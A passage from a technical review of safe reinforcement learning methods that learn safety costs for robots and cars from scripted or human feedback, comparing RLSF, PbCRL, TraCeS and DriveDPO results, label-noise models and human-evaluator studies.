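RLSF's reward figures somewhat understate its performance, because Chirra and colleagues compare its average over six runs with the single best known-cost run. RLSF fell clearly short of that run in Blocked Swimmer (71%), Car Circle (65%) and the two Push tasks (50% with Car and 45% with Point). In Point Push, the best known-cost run earned 6.0, but known-cost runs in Li and colleagues' study averaged 4.8 at the same limit, so part of the gap there may come from comparing an average with a lucky run.

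Its safety record was good but not perfect. In Car Goal, the average cost was 41.3 against a limit of 40, though training with the known cost also exceeded the limit, at 41.7. In Point Circle, the robot was unsafe in 1.9% of steps, or nearly ten steps per episode, which is above the 1% that Chirra and colleagues treat as safe. Two baselines that learned by imitating good runs were unsafe in 11% and 35% of steps in that task, even though they received a label for every trajectory.

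In all three Driver scenarios, RLSF's violations were comparable to those of a policy trained on the known cost. However, the feedback came from a script that labelled every step of the trajectories it was shown. The result shows that a policy can learn from a cost function fitted to step-by-step labels, but not that a car can learn to drive safely from a person's judgements of whole manoeuvres.

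PbCRL's Driver results are better evidence on this point because its feedback covered whole runs. Its average cost was 0.07 on the blocked road and 0.08 in the lane change, both under the limit of 0.1. If each unsafe step costs 1, that limit allows an average of one unsafe step in every ten drives. Li and colleagues did not test the overtaking scenario, where oncoming traffic makes a mistake more serious. In the robot tasks, PbCRL stayed within all six limits and earned at least 87% of the reward earned by training with the known cost, except in Push, where it earned 67%.

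### What the TraCeS averages hide

TraCeS met the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian did with the true cost because its target is stricter. PPO-Lagrangian targets an average cost of 25, so its average can easily end up slightly higher. TraCeS requires 90% of runs to stay within 25, and the mathematical shortcut it uses makes that requirement even stricter.

In DroneRun, a simulated drone task with 200-step episodes, the TraCeS policy had an average cost of 13.6 and a reward of 440. PPO-Lagrangian with the known cost earned 459, but its cost of 33.2 was well over the limit. The PID version earned 450 at a cost of 10.2. A simple baseline that learns a cost and threshold together also met the limit, with a cost of 18.1 and a reward of 446. The advantage of TraCeS in this task is that it needs fewer labels. It used about 3,500 labelled trajectories, while the baseline used 6,000. When both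 had only 1,000, TraCeS had a cost of 7.8 and the baseline's cost rose to 45.8.

Individual policies can also exceed the cost limit of 25 when the average is below it. In Walker2d, the cost averaged 24.1 over eight training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9. If the results are normally distributed, about two in five policies trained this way would exceed the limit. Low and colleagues' constraint is supposed to control the share of acceptable runs, but for these tests they report average costs instead.

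The policies respond to the labels and are not just cautious in general, since their average cost rose when the requirement was loosened. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, lowering the required share of acceptable runs from 90% to 50% raised the average cost from 18 to 49 in Hopper and from 21 to 41 in CarRun. In another test, the required share stayed at 90%, but the script accepted runs with a cost of up to 50. The average cost rose in all four tasks tested, and in Ant it nearly doubled, from 19.5 to 38.9.

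However, the policies took more risk with little gain in reward. Lowering the required share to 50% left reward almost unchanged in three of four tasks and reduced it in Hopper. Raising the limit from 25 to 50 reduced reward in three of four tasks, even though any policy that satisfies the lower limit also satisfies the higher one.

Two tasks in the comparison with RLSF also show that these robots can move fast without using up the allowance. Low and colleagues ran RLSF on eight of their tasks, and TraCeS earned more reward in six. But in Walker2d, RLSF earned 2,798 at a cost of 0.3, while TraCeS earned 2,211 at a cost of 24.1. RLSF also earned more reward at a lower cost in HalfCheetah. The comparison isn't even, because RLSF used more labelled trajectories in both tasks and was given the threshold.

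### Why the same method scores differently in different papers

On the Point Goal task, RLSF earned a reward of 24.65 in its own paper and 5.78 in Li and colleagues' paper. The table gives RLSF's reward and true cost, with the cost limit in brackets, for four of the tasks that appear in more than one of the three studies.

| Task | Chirra and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Low and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
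| Point Goal | 24.65 / 35.1 (40) | 5.78 / 8.2 (20) | not tested |
| Point Push | 2.68 / 30.5 (35) | 1.07 / 20.1 (35) | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 2,113 / 0.6 (0) | 2,084 / 3.3 (5) | 2,469 / 0.5 (25) |
| Walker2d | 2,783 / 0.5 (0) | 2,415 / 3.7 (5) | 2,798 / 0.3 (25) |

The lower limit in Goal explains only a little of the difference. With the true cost, the best run earned a reward of 26.2 at a limit of 40, and runs averaged 23.5 at a limit of 20. In Push, both studies set the limit at 35, and RLSF's reward still fell by more than half.

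The difference in labels matters more. Chirra and colleagues had a script label every step in Goal and Push, which took millions of labels. Li and colleagues gave every method 20,000 queries and attribute RLSF's poor results to labels on long segments. In Goal, its learned cost ended at 89.5, while the true cost was 8.2. With a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 20, a learned cost that high raises the weight by about 0.7 each round, so the policy is penalized more and more for entering harmless places. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where Chirra and colleagues also used whole-run labels, the figures are much closer.

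The Goal result also shows that raising the cost limit to offset the overstatement would be risky. The overstatement was about 81, so the limit would rise from 20 to about 101. A policy that then learned to avoid the false alarms could commit around 100 real violations per episode and still meet the limit.

Both experiments are fair. The first measures how well RLSF works when detailed labels take no effort to collect, and the second when feedback is limited, which is closer to what a team with human evaluators would face.

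In other tasks, the cost limit strongly affects the reward. When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 in every task, the reward from known-cost training fell from 4.8 to 1.8 in Push and from 9.0 to 2.6 in Button. PbCRL also slightly exceeded the limit in HalfCheetah and Push, with costs of 20.3 and 20.7. It is therefore hard to judge a method by its reward without knowing the limit and the type of label used.

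### Moving a learned cost to another robot

Chirra and colleagues also tested whether a cost learned with one robot can be reused to train another. They learned a cost with Point, the simplest robot, and kept it fixed while training the four-legged Doggo from scratch. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Trained on the true cost | Trained on Point's learned cost |
|---|---|---|
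| Doggo Circle: reward / unsafe steps | 2.69 / 0.63% | 2.00 / 0.18% |
| Doggo Goal: reward / cost (limit 40) | 1.45 / 40.9 | 1.20 / 37.3 |

The transferred cost kept Doggo at least as safe as the true cost did, and Doggo earned 74% of the reward in Circle and 83% in Goal. This supports the idea that a cost learned on one robot can be reused on another, which would spread the expense of labelling over several robots.

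The test is limited, though. Doggo earned less than 2 in Goal even with the true cost, while Point earned about 25, so neither version of Doggo was doing much of the task. The cost was also fixed, so the test lacked the loop that normally exposes regions the cost function wrongly treats as safe. The cost function can't use readings of the robot's own motion, so it can't recognise a hazard that depends on speed, such as passing close to a person too fast.

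### Training on safety preferences without a cost

A designer can also skip the cost function and train the policy directly on pairs of safer and less safe behaviour. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that plans its path from camera and lidar data. Its network chooses among 8,192 four-second paths obtained by grouping recorded human drives.

Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to favour paths that are both close to what the human driver did and safe according to a score. In the second, the program samples 1,024 paths from the network and picks two. The preferred path $a_w$ has the best combination of safety and similarity to the human's path. The rejected path $a_l$ is the one closest to the human's path among those with a safety score below 0.3. This choice targets plans that look human but end badly, for example by drifting slightly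 out of the lane during an overtake. The network then minimises the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred path more likely and the rejected path less likely, relative to the reference policy. This method has no multiplier that could overshoot, but it also provides no threshold to set and no cost function to inspect or reuse in another car.

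The safety scores don't come from people. NAVSIM, a driving simulator built on recorded data, computes them from a rule:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. A path that crashes or leaves the road scores zero, which is sensible, but progress counts as much as time to collision. A comfortable path that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check scores $7/12$, or 0.58, the same as one that passes the check but makes no progress. Since 0.58 is above the 0.3 cutoff, the program would never use the first path as a rejected example, even if the near miss would alarm a passenger.

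Preference training raised the average score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The collision score rose from 97.9 to 98.5 and the drivable-area score from 97.3 to 98.1. More than half of the average gain came from choosing the rejected path carefully, since pairing the best path with the worst reached only 89.3. The simulator's rule supplied both the scores and the training signal, so these gains don't show that people would find the driving safer. On Bench2Drive, a separate benchmark where the simulation responds to the car's actions, the full method completed 30.6% of routes successfully, compared with 30.0% for the best of the four baselines.

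Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a predefined score can't capture every risk in complex traffic. Human evaluators could in principle replace the score, because the loss depends only on which of two paths is better. But the program finds each pair by scoring many sampled paths, and the training set has about 103,000 scenes, so people could judge only a tiny fraction of the scenes.

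## How scripted feedback differs from human judgement

A scripted evaluator is a short program that converts the simulator's true cost into the kind of answer a person would give. In PbCRL, for example, the script adds up the true costs of two runs and labels the one with the lower total as safer.

Scripts can also imitate differences in taste. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores each clip of a simulated robot from 0 to 1 on three qualities, such as steady posture and keeping to a target speed. Each simulated user has three weights that add up to 1 and calls a clip good if its weighted score is above 0.5. Suppose a clip scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. A user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives it 0.53 and calls it good, while a user with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives it 0.45 and calls it bad.

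Researchers use scripts mostly because experiments with people are expensive, as *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* acknowledges. A script also gives the same answers every time, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment. Because researchers know the true cost, they can also measure how far the learned cost is from it. This comparison showed that RLSF greatly overstated the cost in one Point Goal experiment.

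Scripted feedback is well suited to testing whether an algorithm can recover a cost function from good labels, but it can't show whether people would supply such labels. The papers on RLSF and PbCRL both acknowledge this limitation.

### What a script leaves out

A script reads exact positions from the simulator, while a person watches a video. In Point Circle, a robot 0.69 from the centre line is safe and one at 0.71 is unsafe, but nobody could reliably tell them apart by eye. On a real road, a hazard may also be behind a parked van or outside the camera's view.

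Unlike scripts, human evaluators also get tired. Someone who has watched four hours of uneventful driving can easily overlook a near miss that lasts half a second. Evaluators' standards can shift too. After an hour of crashes, they may accept a rough lane change that they would have rejected at the start. Their labels are then inconsistent even though they paid attention throughout.

People may also judge something other than the coded cost. For example, a person might reject a reckless overtake that breaks none of the rules in Driver's script. That person has noticed something the script omits, but an experiment that scores labels against the coded cost would count that label as a mistake.

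Researchers can script some of these differences, but only those that someone has already noticed. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling*, for example, the scripted feedback depended on earlier events that the current state did not show, to imitate a person who had watched the whole run.

### The usual noise models

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, provides the standard way to make scripted feedback less perfect. It defines several kinds of imperfect evaluator, and Kim and colleagues adapted five of them to good/bad labels on single 50-step clips.

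| Kind of noise | What the script does | Weaker setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | flips the label at random | 10% of labels | 20% of labels |
| Close cases | picks the label at random, with odds that depend on the clip's score | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
| Attention to the end | counts each step less than the one after it | 0.9 times as much | 0.85 times as much |
| Skipped answers | removes the label | 10% of labels | 25% of labels |
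| Ties | records "half good, half bad" near the cutoff | within 0.1 | within 0.2 |

For each label, the program picks one of the five kinds at random. The weaker settings alter 16% of the labels and the stronger ones 28%. The labels express preferences about how a robot moves, not about safety, but the same models could be applied to safety labels.

Giving more weight to the end of a clip could be a serious problem for safety. With the weaker setting, the last 10 of the 50 steps carry 65% of the weight and the first 25 carry less than 7%. A warehouse robot that bumps a shelf early in the clip and then drives smoothly would look safe. Using shorter clips or asking evaluators to mark a hazard as soon as they see it would reduce this error.

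The model for close cases is less realistic than it sounds. If $S$ is the clip's score, the probability of a "good" label is

$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(S-0.5)\big).$$

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with $\beta = 1$ even a perfect clip gets a "good" label only 62% of the time, and every label is close to a coin toss. With $\beta = 20$, a clip that scores 0.6 would get the right label 88% of the time and one that scores 0.9 almost always, which is closer to how people behave. The program uses the $\beta = 1$ noise for a fifth of the labels, which accounts for about half of the 16% that the weaker settings alter, so the test is mostly about random errors.

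In *B-Pref*, the scripted evaluator may skip a comparison when both clips are poor. Kim and colleagues have only one clip per label, so they remove labels at random instead. Skips then no longer depend on what a clip shows, and they only make the dataset smaller. Real evaluators would skip the clips they can't interpret, such as one in which shelving hides half the robot. The cost function would then have the least data about the hazards that are hardest to see.

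Even randomly flipping some of the answers can do a lot of damage. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that a 10% error rate can significantly harm training and that human labellers disagree about 25% of the time. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button. With the true reward, the arm succeeded every time. With a standard method that learned from comparisons, it succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were flipped and 2.3% of the time when 15% were flipped.

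Label smoothing, a common remedy, replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 so that training doesn't treat any answer as certain. In *B-Pref*, it barely helped. Cao and colleagues had more success by starting from a rough hand-written reward, based on the distances between the robot's hand, the button and the goal, and using the comparisons to learn a correction. This raised the success rate to 98.8% with 10% of the answers flipped and to 46% with 15%. A designer could apply this method to safety by writing a simple cost for closeness and learning a correction from people, though these experiments tested only rewards.

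### Errors that depend on what is shown

Random flips affect every comparison equally, but people make more mistakes on clips that are hard to judge. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested scripts whose chance of error depends on the two clips being compared. One script makes more mistakes when the clips are similar. Another makes more when the robot's motor forces differ greatly between the clips, on the theory that large forces make movement look unstable. A third flips the answers to comparisons where the learned reward's prediction is least certain. Hybrid scripts combine these rules.

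They tried these scripts on RIME, a method designed to filter out random flips. RIME compares each answer with the learned reward model's prediction and flags answers that disagree strongly with it as suspect. If the model gives the first clip a 95% chance of being preferred, the expected answer has a loss of $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$ and the opposite answer has a loss of 3.0, so a flipped answer is easy to detect. If the model gives the first clip a 55% chance, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, and a filter can't reliably tell a wrong answer from a right one. Errors concentrated on hard comparisons therefore pass through, and training on them moves the model's predictions further towards the wrong answers.

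The table gives RIME's average return, the total reward per episode, when 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Errors fall on | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| random comparisons | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| clips with different motor forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| comparisons the model finds hard | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| similar clips the model finds hard | 369 | 295 | 156 |

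Every kind of patterned error was worse than random flips for HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but none was worse for Walker. Li, Kethireddy and Das suggest that errors tied to motor forces can be easier to filter because they follow a recognisable pattern. Each figure is an average over only five training runs, which often differed by 100 points or more, so many of the differences could be chance. The drop from 473 to 182 is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The results show that a method's performance with random flips is a poor guide to its performance with other errors, but they don't establish that patterned errors are always worse. RIME also often did worse than methods with no filter. Across the noise types and levels, it was not the best of four methods in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped.

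Errors in comparing similar clips often did limited damage because similar movements earn similar rewards. That result probably doesn't apply to safety, because a safety cost can change sharply between similar movements. For example, two clips of a forklift may look almost identical except that in one the forklift touches someone's arm.

A filter that discards or reverses suspicious labels can even make the model less accurate if most evaluators overlook the same hazard. The model learns to predict "safe" there, so the filter would discard or reverse the rare correct "unsafe" labels because they disagree with the prediction. Collecting more labels from people with the same view of the scene wouldn't help, but a second camera or a contact sensor might.

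### What wrong labels do to RLSF

RLSF scores each state by the fraction of its appearances that fall in segments labelled safe. If evaluators miss a hazard more than half the time, the learned cost function can therefore assign it no cost.

Random flips have a different effect. Suppose a state's correct score is $g$ and the evaluator flips every label with probability $\varepsilon$. With plenty of labels, the new score $g'$ satisfies

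$$g' = (1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,(1-g), \qquad\text{so}\qquad g' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(g-\tfrac12\big).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the flips move the score closer to one half but never across it. With enough labels, RLSF would therefore produce the same costs with 20% of its labels flipped as with none. Errors matter more when labels are scarce. At that flip rate, a hazard that appears in only five segments has a 6% chance of losing its cost, compared with less than 0.1% for one that appears in 25.

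If evaluators always catch nine of ten equally common hazards and always miss the tenth, they miss only 10% of violations overall, but the tenth hazard gets a score of 1 and a cost of zero. A test that flips labels at random would make RLSF look far more robust to this kind of error than it is.

The guarantee that the learned cost never understates the true cost also fails when evaluators overlook violations. A policy that commits two visible violations and 30 overlooked ones per run has a learned cost of 2, so it passes a limit of 4. The training loop usually corrects a cost that is too low, but it can't do so if evaluators can't see the hazard, because every visit adds another "safe" label.

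### What wrong labels do to TraCeS

With imperfect evaluators, TraCeS learns the probability that they will accept a run, which may differ from the probability that the run is acceptable. If they miss a hazard in a share $m$ of runs, a run containing it is accepted with probability $m$ and so costs $-\ln m$. The average cost may be at most $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. If all other runs cost nothing, the share of runs that may contain the hazard is

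$$\frac{-\ln 0.9}{-\ln m}.$$

The share of runs that may contain the hazard is 9% when evaluators miss it 30% of the time, 15% when they miss it 50% of the time and 30% when they miss it 70% of the time. At a 90% miss rate, every run may contain it. TraCeS therefore fails gradually, whereas RLSF switches from full cost to none. The extra strictness of TraCeS's constraint also provides some protection. The policy is supposed to produce acceptable runs at least 90% of the time, and in this example it does so until evaluators miss more than about 35% of the bad ones.

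False alarms cause the opposite problem. If evaluators reject 10% of flawless runs at random, even a perfect policy has an average cost of 0.105, which uses up the entire allowance. If they reject 20%, its average cost is 0.223, and no policy can satisfy the constraint.

Low and colleagues tested random errors by flipping each label with a fixed probability, using 1,000 labelled runs and a true limit of 25. The table gives the policies' average true cost.

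| Task | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | Reward lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 7% |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 | 8% |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 37% |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 19% |

The TraCeS paper concludes that the method is robust to moderate noise. This holds for three of the tasks, but Hopper was well over the limit with only 5% of the labels flipped and at nearly twice the limit with 20%. Training also became less predictable, which the averages do not show. Between no flips and 20%, the standard deviation across training runs grew roughly fourfold in Ant and AntRun, sevenfold in CarRun and twelvefold in Hopper. This variation matters to a designer who can train only one policy.

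Low and colleagues attribute the lost reward to greater caution, because noisier estimates make their constraint stricter. False alarms on good runs would have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Independent flips are also easier to handle than a person's mistakes. Suppose a 1,000-step run becomes unacceptable at step 390 and the script labels it every 20 steps. The 31 labels from step 400 onwards should all be "unacceptable". If 20% of them are flipped, about 25 are still correct, and the estimator can use these to correct for the flips because an unacceptable run can't become acceptable again. A person who doesn't notice the violation gets all 31 wrong.

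### What wrong labels do to PbCRL

PbCRL adjusts its learned cost so that the network rejects about the same share of runs as the evaluators do. If 20% of runs truly exceed the limit and evaluators miss 30% of those, they reject only 14% of all runs. PbCRL then calibrates the network to 14%, so about 6% of runs exceed the true limit without being counted.

Random flips shift the calibration in the opposite direction. If 20% of runs are unsafe and evaluators flip 10% of all labels, they reject 90% of the unsafe runs and 10% of the safe ones, or 26% of all runs. The method then becomes too cautious, because the flips mislabel more safe runs than unsafe ones. Testing PbCRL with random flips could therefore suggest that bad labels only lower its reward, when overlooked hazards would make it less safe.

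The two errors can also cancel out in the share of runs rejected. If 20% of runs are unsafe, evaluators who miss 30% of those and wrongly reject 7.5% of the safe ones still reject 20% of all runs, even though 12% of their labels are wrong.

Flipped comparisons can also make the learned model greatly underestimate the cost of severe runs, the problem that PbCRL's dead zone is meant to correct. If evaluators give the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the case, they will prefer a disastrous run to a flawless one in 10% of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a cost gap of only $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

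### Human labels compared with scripted ones

Apart from a small study with TraCeS, the comparisons of human and scripted labels here come from reward learning, and none involves training a safety cost. They show how well people can replace a script when judging how a task is going, but not how well people notice hazards.

Hazards are harder to label reliably partly because they are rare. Suppose 10 clips in 1,000 are unsafe and an evaluator mislabels 5% of all clips. The evaluator correctly labels nine or ten of the unsafe clips but calls about 50 safe ones unsafe, so only 16% of the "unsafe" labels are right. If half the clips were unsafe, 95% of the "unsafe" labels would be right at the same error rate.

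*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) made an early comparison using Atari games. On most games, human feedback worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. It was often comparable to scripted feedback with 40% fewer labels. The paper suggests human error and inconsistency between the contractors who gave the feedback as possible reasons. Contractors also worked at an uneven pace, so their labels could cluster in a narrow part of the policy's behaviour. In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

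The more recent *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents VOTP, a method that starts with just 10 labelled comparisons and uses a video-recognition network to extend the labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. The table compares the results of training on a script's judgements with those of training on people's. The first three rows are scores for simulated walking robots, and the others are success rates for a robot arm.

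| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | Every reward set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweep into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

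The whole difference between the averages comes from the two Walker2d datasets. On the other five datasets, human labels did as well as scripted ones, even though the four people who labelled the robot-arm clips had no robotics background.

The last column, from a separate test by Luu and colleagues, helps in interpreting the others. These policies learn from recorded runs, so they can score well by staying close to good recordings. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, a policy trained with no reward information scored 100.7 and one trained on human comparisons scored 90.8, so the human labels may have done more harm than good there. On the other six datasets, human labels clearly helped.

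Scripted labels aren't always better than human ones. For another Hopper dataset, Luu and colleagues used human labels in their main experiments because scripted labels didn't work with any of the methods, even in large numbers. But ten comparisons are too few to tire anyone, so the study can't show what happens to label quality over a week of work.

Cao and colleagues also tested their method with people. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons about a robot arm opening a window, and the policy learned faster than one trained with a standard method. However, the screen showed each clip's coded reward as a guide. Although the volunteers could ignore it, their answers weren't independent of the script, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge without it.

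### Human error or a wrong reward?

When people disagree with a scripted reward, either the people or the script must be wrong about what the machine should do, but it isn't obvious which. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human comparisons from two datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. People's answers contradicted the scripted reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues describe this as noise and conclude that the quality of the labels limits their method.

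Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a 60% contradiction rate, because people who guessed every time would contradict the coded reward only half the time on average. Chance could account for the excess if the datasets are small. In 100 comparisons, guessing would produce at least 55 contradictions about 18% of the time and at least 60 about 3% of the time. Otherwise, people were probably judging something other than the coded reward, or the records mixed up some of the clips. For instance, the reward adds up points over every step of a clip, while a person may care more about whether the pen is moving the right way at the end.

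Policies trained on these labels still scored 70.2 and 89.0 by the coded reward. Yang and colleagues' method for the pen tasks also included a component that imitates the recorded behaviour, so the good scores could have come from the recordings rather than from useful information in the labels.

When human safety labels disagree with a script, the right interpretation depends on why the labels were collected. A disagreement is an error if the script already defines the cost perfectly and people are only standing in for it. But if people are labelling because nobody could write the cost down, their disagreements with a rough script may be the most valuable labels in the dataset, and treating them all as noise would train the machine to repeat the script's omissions.

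Researchers could learn more by showing people the disputed clips again and asking for their reasons. Answers that change from one day to the next are probably errors. Answers that stay the same, and that other people share, suggest a standard that the script lacks, although everyone may still overlook the same hazard. Researchers can check answers about contact or speed against the simulator's record, but they can't check whether an overtake was reckless that way.

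### Labels made by models

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can also compare clips. Its labels cost much less than human ones and can reflect more context than a short formula. Li, Kethireddy and Das tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and using a robot arm to push a football into a goal. They measured how often the model's labels were wrong, then compared policies trained on those labels with policies trained on labels flipped at random to give the same error rate. Higher returns are better, which in the pole task means closer to zero because the returns are negative.

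| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: wrong answers | 45.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| Pole: return with the model's answers | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| Pole: return with random flips | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |
| Football: wrong answers | 46.3% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Football: return with the model's answers | 5 | 301 | 85 |
| Football: return with random flips | 67 | 362 | 3 |

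In the pole task, the smallest model was wrong almost half the time, yet training on its answers produced a far better policy than training on randomly flipped answers. Most of its errors were on images that looked alike, where a wrong answer does little harm. In the football task, no model's answers produced a policy that succeeded. Error rate did not reliably predict policy quality there, since the 72-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than the 32-billion one but its answers produced a worse policy. The larger models had only one training run each, so these comparisons are rough. The models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

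VOTP's automatic labels support the point about error rates. They matched the script's answers at least 90% of the time on six of the seven datasets, but only 67% for sweeping an object into a hole. Even so, the policy for that task succeeded 57.6% of the time, about the same as the 59.0% for a policy trained with scripted answers for every pair.

Errors this frequent would be much more worrying in a safety cost if they occurred on the dangerous clips. In the football task, the goal sometimes hid most of the ball, and the model could miss it as a person would. A vision-language model given the same camera images as a human evaluator can't see anything hidden from the evaluator, so their agreement that a clip is safe is not evidence that it contains no hidden hazard.

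## Validating with human evaluators

Of the three main methods, only TraCeS was tested with a person supplying the safety labels and judging the resulting policies. Low and colleagues ran the test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body that can topple forwards or backwards. They switched off the usual reward, so the policy learned from the safety labels alone and only had to stay upright for 150 steps. One annotator watched the runs and labelled those in which the body fell as violations. The researchers trained three policies with each method, using 100 labelled trajectories per policy. The annotator then judged ten new runs of each policy without knowing which method had produced it.

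| | TraCeS | RLSF | Baseline that learns a cost and a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Out of 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Out of 10, for each policy | 9, 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 7, 2, 1 |

The paper gives just the averages and standard deviations, but only the counts in the last row are consistent with them. Much of TraCeS's lead over RLSF comes from one policy. If we leave out each method's best policy, TraCeS stayed upright in 11 of 20 runs and RLSF in 9.

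Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is more robust to sparse and noisy human feedback. The labels were sparse, and it is encouraging that the policy learned anything from 100 yes-or-no answers from a person. But nobody measured how noisy the labels were, and a fall is about as easy to see as a hazard can be. A program could have checked the annotator's labels by detecting falls from the angle of the body. The policy also had no task that rewarded taking risks. Even so, the best method's policies fell in a third of their runs, whereas the usual target for TraCeS is 90% acceptable runs.

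A fuller validation has to answer three questions, and each needs its own data:

- Do evaluators agree with each other? Several people have to judge the same clips.
- Does the learned cost predict judgements it was not fitted to? Researchers have to freeze the cost function and collect new labels from people who did not help to train it.
- Is the trained policy safe? Researchers need new runs of the finished policy, picked at random.

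Doing well on one measure is weak evidence of doing well on others. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build towers of blocks in a cramped room while a robot drove among them. The robot used five methods to predict where people would walk. The standard score, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, did not reliably predict how well the robot moved or what people thought of it. A safety cost's accuracy on recorded clips could be an equally poor guide to how a robot using it behaves and what people think of that robot.

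### Who should judge

The choice of evaluators depends on whose safety is at stake. Passengers can judge whether a car's braking alarmed them, but a cyclist can better judge how close the car came. Trained operators know what a robot's sensors can miss and how long it takes to stop, but they may have grown used to behaviour that would frighten a visitor. If a warehouse robot operates around both staff and visiting drivers, researchers should recruit evaluators from both groups and report their answers separately.

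Most studies recruit whoever is available. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to a learning robot. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, about the scale of the five-student takeover experiment described earlier. The larger studies did not recruit the people who would eventually work with the robot. Only one of the 20 studies measured perceived safety.

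Screening can also make a robot look safer. In the apartment-hallway study by Shiba and colleagues, all 42 participants were company employees. The researchers excluded people with past traumatic experiences with robots, which protected those people but probably removed some of the lowest safety ratings. They also dropped one participant who deliberately provoked the robot. That is reasonable when comparing ways of passing someone in a corridor, but a delivery robot in a real building will meet people who provoke it. Shiba and colleagues say future studies should include children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

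### Running the sessions

Evaluators need written criteria before they see a clip. For a warehouse robot, the instructions might read: "Mark the clip unsafe if the robot touches a person, or if a person has to stop or step aside to avoid contact. Ignore slowness." A few practice clips, with the correct answers explained, then show whether evaluators have understood the criteria. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants could practise on as many clips of simulated robots as they liked, so they knew the range of behaviour before their ratings counted.

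The wording and timing of a question can change the answers. Coroiu and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 44 people who sorted crates while a robot carried the crates back and forth. Participants judged whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance" from others. When prompts appeared at fixed points in the work, 93% of answers were positive. When people gave feedback whenever they liked, 78% of answers were positive, and the feedback matched their later ratings of perceived safety much better. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the prompts arrived just as the robot completed a task, which may have made people more generous. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always technically "sufficient". Evaluators could mark a moment as soon as it worries them and give an overall verdict afterwards, which would capture both kinds of answer.

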